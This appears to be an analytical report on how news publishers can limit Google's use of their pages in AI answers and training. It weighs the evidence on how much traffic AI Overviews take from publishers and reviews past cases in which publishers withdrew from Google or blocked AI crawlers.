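| data-nosnippet | Continues | Stays | Leaves out marked passages | Leave out marked passages | Not covered |
| Refusal at the server (such as a 403) | Fails, and Googlebot tries less often | Removed | None | Excluded | No new copies for the crawlers refused |

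PPC Land notes in its coverage of the AI opt-out that no single control applies to every stage, so a publisher that wants to keep its full listing but refuse both AI answers and training needs two, the opt-out and Google-Extended.

Blocking Googlebot doesn't stop all of Google's bots either. GoogleOther, which Google's teams may use for internal research, follows rules under a separate label in robots.txt. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Adds Pageburst & 11 Other Existing Bots To Its Crawler Docs* that another bot, pageburst, renders pages for Google Ads and ignores robots.txt.

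### What happens after a block

Google can know that a page exists without reading it. If other sites link to a USA Today article, Google can collect the article's address and the link text from pages it can still crawl. It may then list the article as a bare link with no description, even if robots.txt blocks Googlebot from opening it.

A bare link could slightly reduce the traffic a famous newspaper loses. Many existing readers type a paper's name into Google to reach its home page, and the link would be enough for them. It would help much less with a new article, which few other sites have linked to and whose text Google cannot match to a query. The bare link also could not be a source in an AI answer, because Google requires source pages to be eligible for a text preview.

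A publisher that also wanted to remove the bare links might add noindex to its pages, but this would fail while robots.txt still blocked Googlebot, because Googlebot can't read an instruction on a page it isn't allowed to fetch. The publisher would have to let Googlebot crawl the pages until it had read the noindex instruction.

A block also takes time to work. Google generally keeps its copy of a robots.txt file for up to 24 hours, so Googlebot may keep crawling for a day after the change. After that, Google can't read new articles, and a news site would lose search traffic to those first. Older pages drop out of the results gradually, on no fixed schedule.

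Controls on a page take effect only after Googlebot returns to it. Googlebot may visit a news site's home page every few minutes but wait a month to revisit a page that hasn't changed for years. In its guide to AI features, Google tells owners to allow several days to several months. The search consultant Glenn Gabe tried nosnippet on one of his own posts in May 2024. In *How to remove content and links from Google’s AI Overviews*, he says the post was back in an AI Overview on 21 May, despite the instruction, and gone again by 23 May.

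Even a short trial of leaving Google could also reduce a publisher's traffic after the trial ended, because Google increases its crawling gradually when a server stops returning errors.

### Why Google did not offer a separate control sooner

Google considered letting publishers stay in Search while keeping their content out of its AI features, according to an internal document from the search antitrust case that Bloomberg reported on in May 2025. Google ruled this out, and the reason given in the document was that offering publishers the choice would make training AI models for Search too complicated. Google responded that the document was an early list of options and did not reflect what was feasible or what it had decided.

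Google's public position changed under regulatory pressure. In January 2026, on the day the CMA opened a consultation on new requirements for Google Search, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring a specific opt-out. PPC Land reports that in February Google called building a separate opt-out for AI Overviews a substantial engineering challenge.

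Some of that difficulty was probably real. Google had to exclude a page from AI answers while keeping its ordinary preview, on a results page where the two increasingly overlap. But it could already keep a page's text out of AI answers with nosnippet, and it already used robots.txt labels to separate products that share a crawler. By June it had agreed to comply with the British regulator's ruling and to test the new control. Four months was a short time to get that far with an obstacle that had supposedly justified the old arrangement, which Penske Media calls coercive in its lawsuit. Judging by the trial document, Google was more likely unwilling than unable to separate AI answers from ordinary search.

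### The shared refusal for AI training

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt instruction for refusing AI training. Until then, publishers had to find each company's label and write a separate rule for it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from the draft standard:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
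Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This opts the whole site, except its press kit, out of training. As with Google-Extended, the first line names a use of the content instead of a crawler. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the draft and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

The timing was slightly awkward for Google because, eight days earlier, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) had covered a Google video explaining that the robots.txt standard governs crawling, not what happens to the content. The new instruction uses the same file to state a preference that the companies have volunteered to respect, without changing the standard.

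None of the four companies was honouring the instruction when they announced it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google intends to start early that year. OpenAI said it would do so in "the coming months", while Anthropic had started building support but gave no date. Microsoft is also retiring its older method, so sites that rely on its NoArchive or NoCache tags to refuse AI use will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

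Google plans to treat the shared instruction as blocking Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended, according to a post by its search advocate John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). So the instruction won't affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, just as Google-Extended doesn't.

Blocking Google-Extended will also keep a site out of grounded replies in the Gemini app, whose links can send it visitors. A publisher might reasonably want to refuse training but still receive those visits. Mueller writes that sites can allow Google-Extended to remain eligible for these replies, but doing so also permits training. Publishers would therefore face a smaller version of the choice they have complained about in Search.

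### How Cloudflare sorts crawlers

Cloudflare decides which crawlers to block by default based on their purpose. Search crawlers gather pages so a service can list them, training crawlers gather text to build models, and agents visit pages to carry out tasks for users. According to PPC Land, the defaults in force since 15 September 2026 block only training crawlers and agents.

Googlebot doesn't fit into one group because it gathers pages for both ordinary results and AI answers, and Google may also train on them if the site hasn't blocked Google-Extended. Cloudflare's defaults seem unlikely to block Googlebot, since that would remove new customers' sites from Google Search, although EMARKETER reads the defaults as blocking such mixed crawlers too.

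Publishers want their pages to appear in Google search but not be used in its AI answers, and Cloudflare can't achieve this by admitting or blocking Googlebot. If Cloudflare admits Googlebot as a search crawler, Google can still use the pages in AI answers. If Cloudflare blocks it, Google gets an error instead of the page and eventually removes the page from its index. Cloudflare can control who fetches a page, but only Google can keep its copy in search while leaving it out of AI answers. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Adweek that the company wanted a technical solution that would keep publishers discoverable without giving their content away.

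Cloudflare also publishes figures comparing how many pages crawlers fetch with how many readers they send back. PPC Land reports ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000 crawls per referred visit. At those rates, a site that served a million pages to a crawler would get between about 20 and 8,500 visits. The ratio is useful for bots that only collect text for a chatbot, but it is harder to interpret for Google, because a single fetch by Googlebot can supply both a link that brings readers and an AI answer that keeps them away.

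## How much traffic have AI answers taken from publishers?

When an AI Overview appears in Google's results, people click through to other websites about 40% less often, according to the first randomised experiment to measure this. A publisher's total visits from Google fall by less than that, because many searches still have no Overview. Google traffic to most publishers has dropped since 2024, in some cases by more than half, though a few large ones have gained. AI answers are only one of several causes of the decline.

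### The randomised experiment

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their browser. Each installed an extension that recorded their desktop browsing for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

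The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so very few can have changed their behavior because they guessed the study's purpose.

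Randomising matters because searches that get an Overview are more often questions with a short answer, and people might click less on those anyway. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by comparing two groups only on searches for which Google had produced an Overview, which only one group saw.

The widely reported 39.8% cut in clicks to outside sites comes from a June 2026 revision of the paper, which PPC Land covered. The first draft, in April, put the cut at 38%. The revised figure draws on 68,089 searches, about 41% of which triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked an average of 0.37 links to outside sites per search, compared with 0.62 for people who didn't see it. Of the same searches, 73% ended without a visit to any outside site when people saw the Overview, compared with 54% when they didn't.

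The 39.8% is the share of clicks lost on searches with an Overview, not the share of all Google traffic that publishers have lost. It covers clicks to every kind of outside site, including shops and Wikipedia, but not clicks on advertisements. Across all searches in the April draft, the group with Overviews clicked 0.52 links per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group without them. Part of that gap comes from a small difference on searches that had no Overview in either group, which could easily be chance. Without that difference, the fall is nearer 15%.

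The extension changed nothing on searches without an Overview, and the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate on those searches, 0.63 and 0.66 links per search. If the extension itself had made people click more, the gap should have been larger.

Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding one of these raised clicks by 88%, and clicks on the first ordinary result rose from 0.12 to 0.23 per search. The sites Google ranked highest therefore had the most to lose. Hiding an Overview lower down made no difference, although Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

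The effect also seems to depend on the type of search. PPC Land reports a clear effect on searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The effect on searches for a particular site, such as a newspaper's, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is rough because there were far fewer of those searches, but it suggests that readers who already know which paper they want still reach it.

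Google's response to such findings is that the remaining clicks are, in Reid's words, "higher-quality clicks". If Overviews mainly stopped visits from people who would have left the page at once, publishers would lose little of value. Agarwal and Sen tested this in the June revision by measuring how often people returned to the results page, how often they left within ten seconds and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. The measures don't cover subscriptions or purchases, but they give no sign that the lost visits were worth less than the rest.

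People also didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more, since both groups searched about equally often. The links inside Overviews didn't replace those clicks either. They received about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen's later summary of the work.

In AI Mode, people clicked 0.36 outside links per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 for people who used Google as usual. This comparison is much weaker because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were no longer a random sample. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which if anything overstates AI Mode's clicks per search.

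The experiment has other limits for a news publisher. It leaves out phones and the Discover feed, its participants were paid volunteers, and it doesn't separate news sites from other websites. It also ended three months before Google redesigned its search box in May. The 40% figure is good evidence that Overviews cause a large loss of clicks on the searches where they appear, but it is a much less certain guide to how much traffic one newspaper loses.

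### Pew's browsing study and the marketing firms' figures

The Pew Research Center's study is older and observational, but its participants came from a panel recruited to represent US adults. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The researchers tracked 900 people, who made 68,879 different searches in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

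Pew first published these results in July 2025. The 2026 paper adds statistical controls but uses the same data, so it doesn't show how people search now. The gap in clicks remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. They don't claim that AI answers caused the gap, because they couldn't control for every factor, such as how easy a question was to answer in a sentence.

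Google dismissed Pew's work as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The method does have a weakness. Pew collected fresh copies of the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after people had seen the originals in March, and Google might have added or removed Overviews in between. Such errors would normally shrink the measured difference between pages with and without an Overview, so the true gap could well be wider.

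Pew's 47% relative fall in click rates is close to the experiment's 40%, but the rates themselves are far apart. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person opened matched a link in its copy of the results, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click to an outside site. The two studies therefore support each other on the size of the relative fall, but their click rates shouldn't be compared directly.

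Marketing firms have reported larger numbers. Ahrefs, which sells search data, found that the click-through rate for the top-ranking page was 58% lower when an Overview appeared, up from 34.5% in its April 2025 study. Ahrefs' *New Research* compared 150,000 search terms that had Overviews with 150,000 that didn't, in December 2023 and December 2025. The result covers only the page in first place, which is where the experiment found the largest loss.

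Seer Interactive (2026), a marketing agency, reported a 61% fall in click-through rates on searches with Overviews, based on its clients' data between June 2024 and September 2025. Click-through rates also fell on searches without Overviews, so something else must have been reducing clicks as well. Seer also reported a 68% fall in ad clicks on searches with Overviews, yet hiding Overviews in the experiment made no measurable difference to ad clicks. Before-and-after comparisons like Seer's therefore probably overstate the losses caused by Overviews.

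The largest figure comes from DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro. It told Britain's competition regulator that AI Overviews had cut its click-through rates by "as much as 89%" in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel. Search Engine Journal says the drop was for certain searches. The figure is a worst case from a company that was pressing the regulator to act, and it doesn't mean that the Daily Mail lost 89% of its Google readers.

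### From click-through rates to visits

Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a month from Google Search, and 30,000 of them come from searches that now show an AI Overview. If clicks on those searches fall by 40%, the site loses 12,000 visits, or 12% of its search traffic. If about a fifth of the site's visits come from Google, as they do for the typical large American publisher in Kint's figures, its total traffic falls by only about 2.4%.

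Even a very large drop in clicks from certain searches can matter little to a site if those searches brought it few readers. If they used to bring 2% of its Google clicks, an 89% drop reduces its total Google clicks by about 1.8%.

Exposure varies a lot between publishers. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that in May 2025, Overviews appeared for 40 of the 100 search terms that brought the most traffic to People, but for only 21 at The Washington Post and 20 at the New York Post. If each term brought the same number of visits and Overviews cut clicks by 40%, People would have lost about 16% of that traffic and the other two about 8%. Overviews have spread so much since then that these counts are well out of date, but a site that answers questions about celebrities' ages is still likely to lose more than one that breaks political stories.

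The growth agency Graphite, using Similarweb's data, found that Overviews cut click-through rates by around 35% and appeared on around 30% of searches, which would imply a loss of roughly 10% of clicks. But Press Gazette reports that Google traffic to the 40,000 largest websites in the United States fell by only 2.5% in 2025. Overviews had already taken some clicks in 2024, which would make the 2025 fall smaller, and people may also have searched more. Google traffic to newspapers fell by 11%, while traffic to the world news and media category rose by 4%.

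### What the traffic counts show

Chartbeat probably has the best broad data, because publishers use its software to measure their own visitors, so it doesn't have to estimate them. Visits from Google Search to the hundreds of publishers in its latest count fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the rate of the previous year, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If the counts for both years cover similar publishers, those publishers now get about half as many visits from Google Search as in July 2024.

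The size of the measured fall can depend heavily on the starting date. An earlier Chartbeat count of more than 2,500 news sites, reported in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, found that Google traffic fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. But Library Learning Space (2026) gives a fall of only 21% between May 2023 and November 2025. For both to be right, Google traffic must have risen by almost a fifth between May 2023 and November 2024, when the United States held a presidential election. Some of the 33% was therefore the ordinary drop after an election. The latest figure of 40% doesn't have this problem because it starts from July 2025.

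Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports Chartbeat data showing that visits from search engines fell by 60% over two years for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites with up to 100,000, and 22% for larger ones. Total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, partly because more readers came directly or moved from one page to another on the same site. A small site that depended on search and has no well-known name is less likely to make up its losses this way.

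Other counts also show a large fall. Define Media Group, which manages search strategy for publishers, examined Google Search Console click data for 64 of them. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover*, reports that their search traffic had fallen by 42% since AI Overviews launched. Almost all the growth in their Google traffic came from breaking news in Discover. The technology publisher Ziff Davis reported that its visits from unpaid Google results fell by about 37%, according to Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*.

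In Britain, the Association of Online Publishers commissioned a study of eight large groups with 10.8 billion page views between them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that visits from Google fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The headline's prediction that traffic will halve assumes a similar fall every quarter until the third quarter of 2027. Two neighbouring quarters are a poor basis for that, since news and search habits vary with the season. Even so, the assumed rate of decline is about 25% a year, which is slower than the 40% Chartbeat has since recorded.

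The table below gives the Journal's corrected Semrush figures for individual publishers. A dash means that the coverage in PPC Land gives no figure.

| Publisher | Google visits, June 2025 to June 2026 | Change in twelve-month average |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | – | +16% |
| BBC | – | +15% |
| People | – | −3% |
| The Wall Street Journal | – | −18% |
| Time | – | −27% |
| USA Today | −18% | −28% |
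| Reuters | – | −35% |
| Business Insider | −31% | −43% |
| The Washington Post | – | −44% |
| Politico | −20% | – |
| CNN | −31% | – |

USA Today and Business Insider did better in the June comparison than in the twelve-month average. This suggests their steepest losses came earlier in the year, which fits Reed's comment in November that search traffic had stopped falling from quarter to quarter.

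Semrush's estimate that traffic to People fell by 3% is harder to believe. People Inc. told investors that Google search traffic to its main brands had fallen by 40% in a year. Both numbers could be right, because People is only one of those brands and the periods differ slightly. If they conflict, the company's own count deserves more weight, because Semrush can only estimate visits from outside.

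### Publishers that gained

Publishers other than The Guardian and the BBC also appear to have gained search traffic. XSquareSEO, a search marketing firm in India, compared Semrush's estimates of search traffic to 44 large publishers in the two years before June 2024 and the two years after, and found that the combined total had risen by 5%. According to PPC Land, The New York Times gained 39% and the BBC 23%, while Vox and The Atlantic each lost more than half.

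More than three-quarters of the group's gain came from the sports site ESPN, whose estimated visits rose from 4.72 billion to 6.85 billion. Visits to the other 43 publishers grew by only about 1%. A 24-month average can also hide a decline within the period. Traffic could have been high during the election in late 2024 and well below its old level by May 2026, and the average would still show a rise.

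Axios supposedly had the largest gain, at 80%. But its chief executive, VandeHei (2026), wrote in July in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios. Although he was describing the most recent months and had an argument to make, he can see the site's real numbers, so it would be unwise to rely on the 80% figure.

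XSquareSEO thinks Google is favouring publishers that people already know and trust. The New York Times and the BBC fit that explanation, but the Washington Post, which lost 35%, doesn't. The study still gives reason not to assume that every publisher has lost out, and the losses it found among general-interest magazines and websites are too large to be explained by small errors in the estimates.

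An earlier Chartbeat analysis of 565 news sites in the United States and Britain found that search supplied 15.5% of their traffic in January 2019 and 19% in July 2025, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reports. This is sometimes used to argue that nothing much has changed, but search's share of traffic can hold steady while total visits fall. The share also includes Discover, and the data end just as the year of the 40% fall begins.

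### Google's figures

Reid has said that total clicks from Google to websites are "relatively stable", and Google told the Journal that its AI features send billions of clicks to the web every week. Google doesn't appear to have published the counts behind either statement, or a breakdown by type of site.

Reid could be right about the web as a whole, since the 2.5% fall that Graphite found across 40,000 sites in 2025 is close to stable. But Google's total includes shops, forums and video sites, so it can stay level while newspapers lose readers. Reid also made the statement in August 2025, before most of the decline in Chartbeat's latest count.

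Stable clicks would be harder to reconcile with the experiment unless people are searching much more. If Overviews reduce clicks per search by 15%, searches have to rise by about 18% to keep total clicks the same. Google may well have had that much growth, since it says people are using AI search more. However, Agarwal and Sen found no sign that Overviews made people search more often, so the growth would need another cause.

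Google could settle how many clicks AI Overviews take from publishers by hiding the Overviews from some users and publishing the results. It must be far better placed to run such tests than two academics using a browser extension.

Google gives each site some information about AI answers in Search Console. Ziff Davis cited the tool's AI report when it announced its decline, but the comparison it used covers impressions, which count how often a site's pages appear, not how many readers visit. Digiday reports that publishers hoped the court in the American antitrust case over Search would at least make Google provide more data on how AI answers affect clicks, but that the ruling brought them little immediate relief.

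### How much of the decline comes from other causes?

Google changes its rankings several times a year, and a site that drops from first place to fifth will lose visitors with or without an AI Overview. One broad change, which Google calls a core update, ended on 17 July 2025. Three publishers told Digiday that their traffic began to stabilise afterwards. In the same week, Google confirmed it was testing AI summaries in Discover and added an AI Mode button to its search bar, and publishers said they couldn't separate the effects. Google released another core update in May 2026 and a spam update in June, just before the end of the Journal's June-to-June comparison.

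Some losses also began before AI Overviews launched. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and HuffPost's by just over half in three years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the Dreier Roundtable. Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. Publishers also add paywalls, cut staff and publish less, all of which can reduce search traffic.

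News events also affect traffic. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that American visits to about 100 leading news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. That count includes visits from every source, not just Google, and it starts when election news had pushed traffic to a peak.

Publishers also lose traffic when readers ask ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google. This loss shows up as fewer searches rather than fewer clicks per search. Chatbots send few of these readers on to publishers. Chartbeat found that page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled in 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views from links. Google's AI answers didn't cause this loss, so publishers wouldn't recover the traffic if Google removed AI Overviews.

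By a rough calculation, the spread of Overviews would explain only part of the 40% fall in Google traffic that Chartbeat recorded between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Similarweb and Semrush found Overviews on 13% to 20% of searches at the start of that period and on 43% to 48% at the end. If each Overview cuts clicks by 40%, that increase would reduce Google traffic by about 10% to 15%. With Ahrefs' much higher estimate of 58%, the reduction would be about 15% to 22%.

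On these assumptions, the spread of Overviews accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the latest decline. The true share could be higher, because Overviews may have spread faster on the searches that matter to publishers, and the calculation leaves out AI Mode. People outside Google can't tell how many visits AI Mode has taken from publishers, because they don't know how many AI Mode searches would otherwise have produced ordinary results.

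## What happened when publishers withdrew from Google or blocked AI crawlers before?

Publishers have usually lost readers when they limited what Google or AI companies could do with their pages. Axel Springer dropped its limits on Google after two weeks in 2014, and large news sites that began blocking AI crawlers in 2023 seem to have lost some visits. But these publishers' articles stayed in Google's ordinary results throughout, so none of them went as far as USA Today Co. and People Inc. are threatening to go.

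### Germany: two weeks without snippets

A German law that took effect in August 2013 let publishers forbid search engines from using more than single words or very short extracts from their articles. VG Media, a copyright society representing about 200 publishers, sued Google in June 2014. It wanted payment for the lines of text and small pictures ("snippets") that Google showed with each link.

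Google told these publishers that it would list their articles by headline alone unless they let it use snippets for free. *Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight* (2014) gave the starting date as 9 October and named bild.de, the website of Germany's best-selling daily, among the sites affected. In the end Axel Springer, which owns Bild and now also Politico, refused free use of snippets from four other sites: Welt, Computer Bild, Sport Bild and Auto Bild. Their snippets disappeared on 23 October. Digiday recalled in July 2026 that Axel Springer had "restricted Google's access", but the four sites remained in Google's results. Their listings looked much as they would today with the nosnippet tag.

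Axel Springer backed down on 5 November, after 13 days. It said clicks from Google's search results had fallen by 40% and from Google News by 80%, according to Firstpost's *Germany's top news publisher Axel Springer bows to Google* (2014). Mathias Döpfner, its chief executive, said the company would have shot itself "out of the market" if it had kept demanding fees. The company estimated that each brand would have lost a seven-figure sum over a full year, according to Softpedia's *German Publisher Axel Springer Finally Agrees to Let Google Use Snippets*.

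Axel Springer had a reason to report heavy losses. In a statement quoted by Softpedia, it said it had wanted to document the effects of the reduced listings for the legal proceedings. Döpfner called the episode "the most successful failure we have ever experienced", according to the International Business Times. But the company also gave Google the free licence it had been refusing, which it is unlikely to have done over a trivial loss.

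Independent estimates of the damage are much smaller. The 2016 draft of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil) used Similarweb's traffic estimates for 109 newspapers in Germany, Spain and France. It compared the change in visits to German papers with the change at French ones over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences, to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. The draft estimated that total visits to Axel Springer's outlets fell by 7%. The published version estimated a fall of 8% and found no significant change across all the outlets that refused Google's terms.

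According to the draft, Axel Springer's visits from search engines fell by 10%, while direct visits, mostly from people who typed in the address or used a bookmark, fell by 7%. Removing snippets shouldn't stop people from visiting directly. Something else may have kept readers away from Axel Springer in those two weeks, or sent more readers to French papers, so the missing snippets might explain only part of the 8% loss.

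The 40% and the 10% could both be right. Axel Springer's 40% refers to clicks from Google to the sites it had restricted, while Calzada and Gil's 10% covers visits from search engines to all the Axel Springer outlets in their data, which may include Bild.

Calzada and Gil attribute part of the loss to rivals that had accepted Google's terms and kept their full listings. They add that some of Axel Springer's best-known papers had visibly slipped in the national rankings, which helped persuade the company to give in. German publishers had hoped to make Google pay, but the law let each one decide whether to charge, so any publisher could gain by waiving the fee while others held out. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, point out that VG Media's members gave a free licence only to Google. Smaller aggregators, which also collect headlines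 from many papers, then cut back or closed their services, leaving Google with fewer competitors.

VG Media complained to the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2015), which declined to open formal proceedings. It accepted that Google could shorten the listings to avoid a lawsuit, but warned that removing a publisher's site from the results entirely could break competition law. The warning limits how far Google could retaliate against a German publisher that demands payment, but it wouldn't help a publisher that had itself blocked Googlebot.

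### Spain: the end of Google News

A Spanish reform that took effect in January 2015 required any service that showed links with extracts from news articles to pay the publishers, who could not waive the fee. Calzada and Gil explain that the ban on waivers was meant to keep publishers acting together, since otherwise some could make exclusive deals with Google at their rivals' expense. Google News carried no advertising, and Google said the fee would make it unprofitable. Google closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, but Spanish papers still received visits from ordinary search.

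The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* found that the closure of Google News in Spain cut daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at sites that already had fewer visits. Advertising revenue seems to have fallen too. The 2016 draft put the average loss at 11%. Sports papers lost the most, while business papers had no significant loss.

As in Germany, direct visits also fell. The 14% drop was slightly larger than the 12% fall in visits from search engines. Calzada and Gil think that aggregators make people aware of papers they later visit directly, which is plausible but doesn't easily explain why direct visits fell more. The attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris on 7 January 2015, three weeks after the closure, also complicates any comparison with France. French papers must have had far more readers than usual that month, which would make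 Spanish traffic look weaker.

Athey and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people within Spain, using the desktop browsing of about 158,000 people who used Microsoft products. They matched each person who had used Google News with others who had not used it but read the same kinds of news, in the same amounts, after it closed. They assumed that people who read alike after the closure have the same tastes, so any difference in their reading before it would be due to Google News.

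By this method, the closure reduced page views on publishers' sites by about 10% among people who had used Google News. Small publishers bore most of the loss. Large ones had no significant change in total traffic, because people opened their home pages more often and their individual articles less. Former Google News users also read less breaking news and less about subjects their favourite papers covered poorly.

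Athey and colleagues describe their result as almost identical to the 11% in Calzada and Gil's 2016 draft, although theirs covers only people who had used Google News and the 11% covers all visitors. If Google News users accounted for a third of a paper's page views, a 10% fall among them would reduce its total by about 3%. The average Spanish paper therefore probably lost less than 10% of its page views, and a famous one may have lost almost none.

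The Spanish case is the most encouraging precedent for publishers that readers already know, such as USA Today and People. But it is a poor guide to leaving Google, because Spanish readers could still find articles through ordinary search. Spanish publishers also didn't get what they wanted, and the newspaper association that had lobbied for the fee was soon urging the government to negotiate with Google.

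Belgian publishers had changed their minds in much the same way. Calzada and Gil recount that Belgian courts barred Google News from linking to the publishers' newspapers without consent, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2011. Soon afterwards, the publishers asked Google to restore the links.

### Google's test without European news

Publishers' bargaining power also depends on what Google would lose if they left. Google tried to measure this while it was negotiating payments under European copyright rules. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes the experiment, which ran from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025. Google removed 13,409 news domains from Search, Discover and Google News for 1% of users in Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Croatia. Another 1% saw the usual results. Clicks from Search to the removed sites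 fell by 97%, so few of their pages were still appearing.

The table shows the differences between the two groups in the last four weeks.

| Google product | Daily users | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77% | +0.02% (no significant change) |
| Discover | −5.47% | −2.03% |
| Google News | +1.54% (no significant change) | Carries no advertising |
| All Google products examined | – | −0.03% (no significant change) |

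Google Search lost a few users but no measurable revenue. Liu suggests that people kept using Google for commercial searches, such as shopping, while using it less for news. The margin of error still allows for a fall of up to 0.48% in Search advertising revenue, or $480 million on every $100 billion, which would matter to publishers seeking a share.

News matters more to Discover, which was still losing users when the test ended. Liu projects that the loss would level off at 7.3%. In Belgium and Denmark, Discover's advertising revenue fell by 9% to 10%. Discover matters to news sites, but it contributes little to Google's total revenue.

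Maher (2025) reports in *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts* that publishers, trade bodies and consultants were sceptical of the findings and that many questioned the test's design. Google had a stake in the findings. Liu (2025), announcing the results in *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, complained of reports that "vastly overestimate the value of news content to Google".

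The test's design has gaps. Google removed only publications based in the European Economic Area, so news from elsewhere stayed. Infobae, an Argentine news site that people in Spain can read as easily as their own papers, was one of the sites that gained the most clicks. A test on 1% of users also can't show what would happen if everyone knew that Google had lost its news and a rival search engine advertised that it still had some. Google measured advertising revenue, not how much worse its AI answers would be without newspapers, and the test ended before Google had previewed AI Mode.

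Even with these gaps, the result is discouraging for any publisher that plans to leave Google on its own. Google removed more than 13,000 sites at once, and its revenue from the affected users barely changed. A single publisher's departure is more likely to matter to Google if Google needs its articles for AI answers, but the experiment did not examine that possibility.

### News sites that blocked AI crawlers

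Many publishers have blocked AI companies' crawlers while still letting Googlebot in. The resulting loss is often given as either 23% or 7% of a site's traffic. Both figures come from the same working paper by two business-school researchers, with the 7% from the newer version. In July 2026, PPC Land attributed the figures to separate studies, although its earlier article *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds* (2026) had correctly described its source as an updated paper.

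The first version of *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) covers 30 large news sites, including CNN, The New York Times and USA Today. Roughly 80% of them blocked one of OpenAI's crawlers at some point, starting in mid-2023. After a site blocked, its monthly visits fell by 23.1% relative to sites that blocked later, according to Similarweb's estimates. Because those estimates might include visits by bots, Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with Comscore's records of desktop browsing by American households and found a fall of 13.9%.

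Neither estimate is very reliable. The confidence interval for the Comscore figure runs from about 2% to 24%. Only about 24 of the 30 sites ever blocked, and the comparison group shrank each time another site did. Zhao and Berman extended the Comscore analysis to 500 news sites. The largest lost about 9% of their visits, but medium-sized sites gained about 60%, which is hard to attribute to blocking AI crawlers. More likely, sites that blocked early differed from those that blocked late in other ways that affected their traffic.

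The April 2026 version, retitled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, adds sites that never blocked to the comparison group and uses three sets of traffic data. Zhao and Berman find about 7% fewer weekly visits within six weeks of a block. After about 20 weeks the difference is no longer statistically significant, which could mean that readers came back or that the estimate became too imprecise. The larger comparison group and the shorter period could both have lowered the figure. The 7% estimate is more reliable than the 23% one, partly because the comparison no longer depends on a shrinking group of sites that would soon block too.

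These losses did not come from the sites disappearing from Google. Zhao and Berman checked for other robots.txt changes made at the same time and found none to the rules for Googlebot or other major search crawlers.

Lost clicks from chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in visits, since chatbots send publishers so few readers. Zhao and Berman suggest instead that a site that blocks AI crawlers appears in fewer AI answers, so fewer people are reminded of it and visit. But this explanation doesn't fit the timing well. GPTBot, the OpenAI crawler that many publishers blocked first, collects text to train models. Blocking it in 2023 would not have removed a newspaper from the version of ChatGPT that people were already using, so it is unclear why visits would fall within six weeks.

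Reuters says it lost no traffic when it blocked unapproved AI bots, and it would probably have noticed a 7% loss.

### Would blocking Googlebot cost more?

A publisher that blocked Googlebot would almost certainly lose a larger share of its Google visits than publishers did in any of these cases. Axel Springer kept its headlines in the results, Spanish papers kept their search listings, and sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler kept all their traffic from Google. According to PPC Land, no comparable data exists on blocking Google's own crawler.

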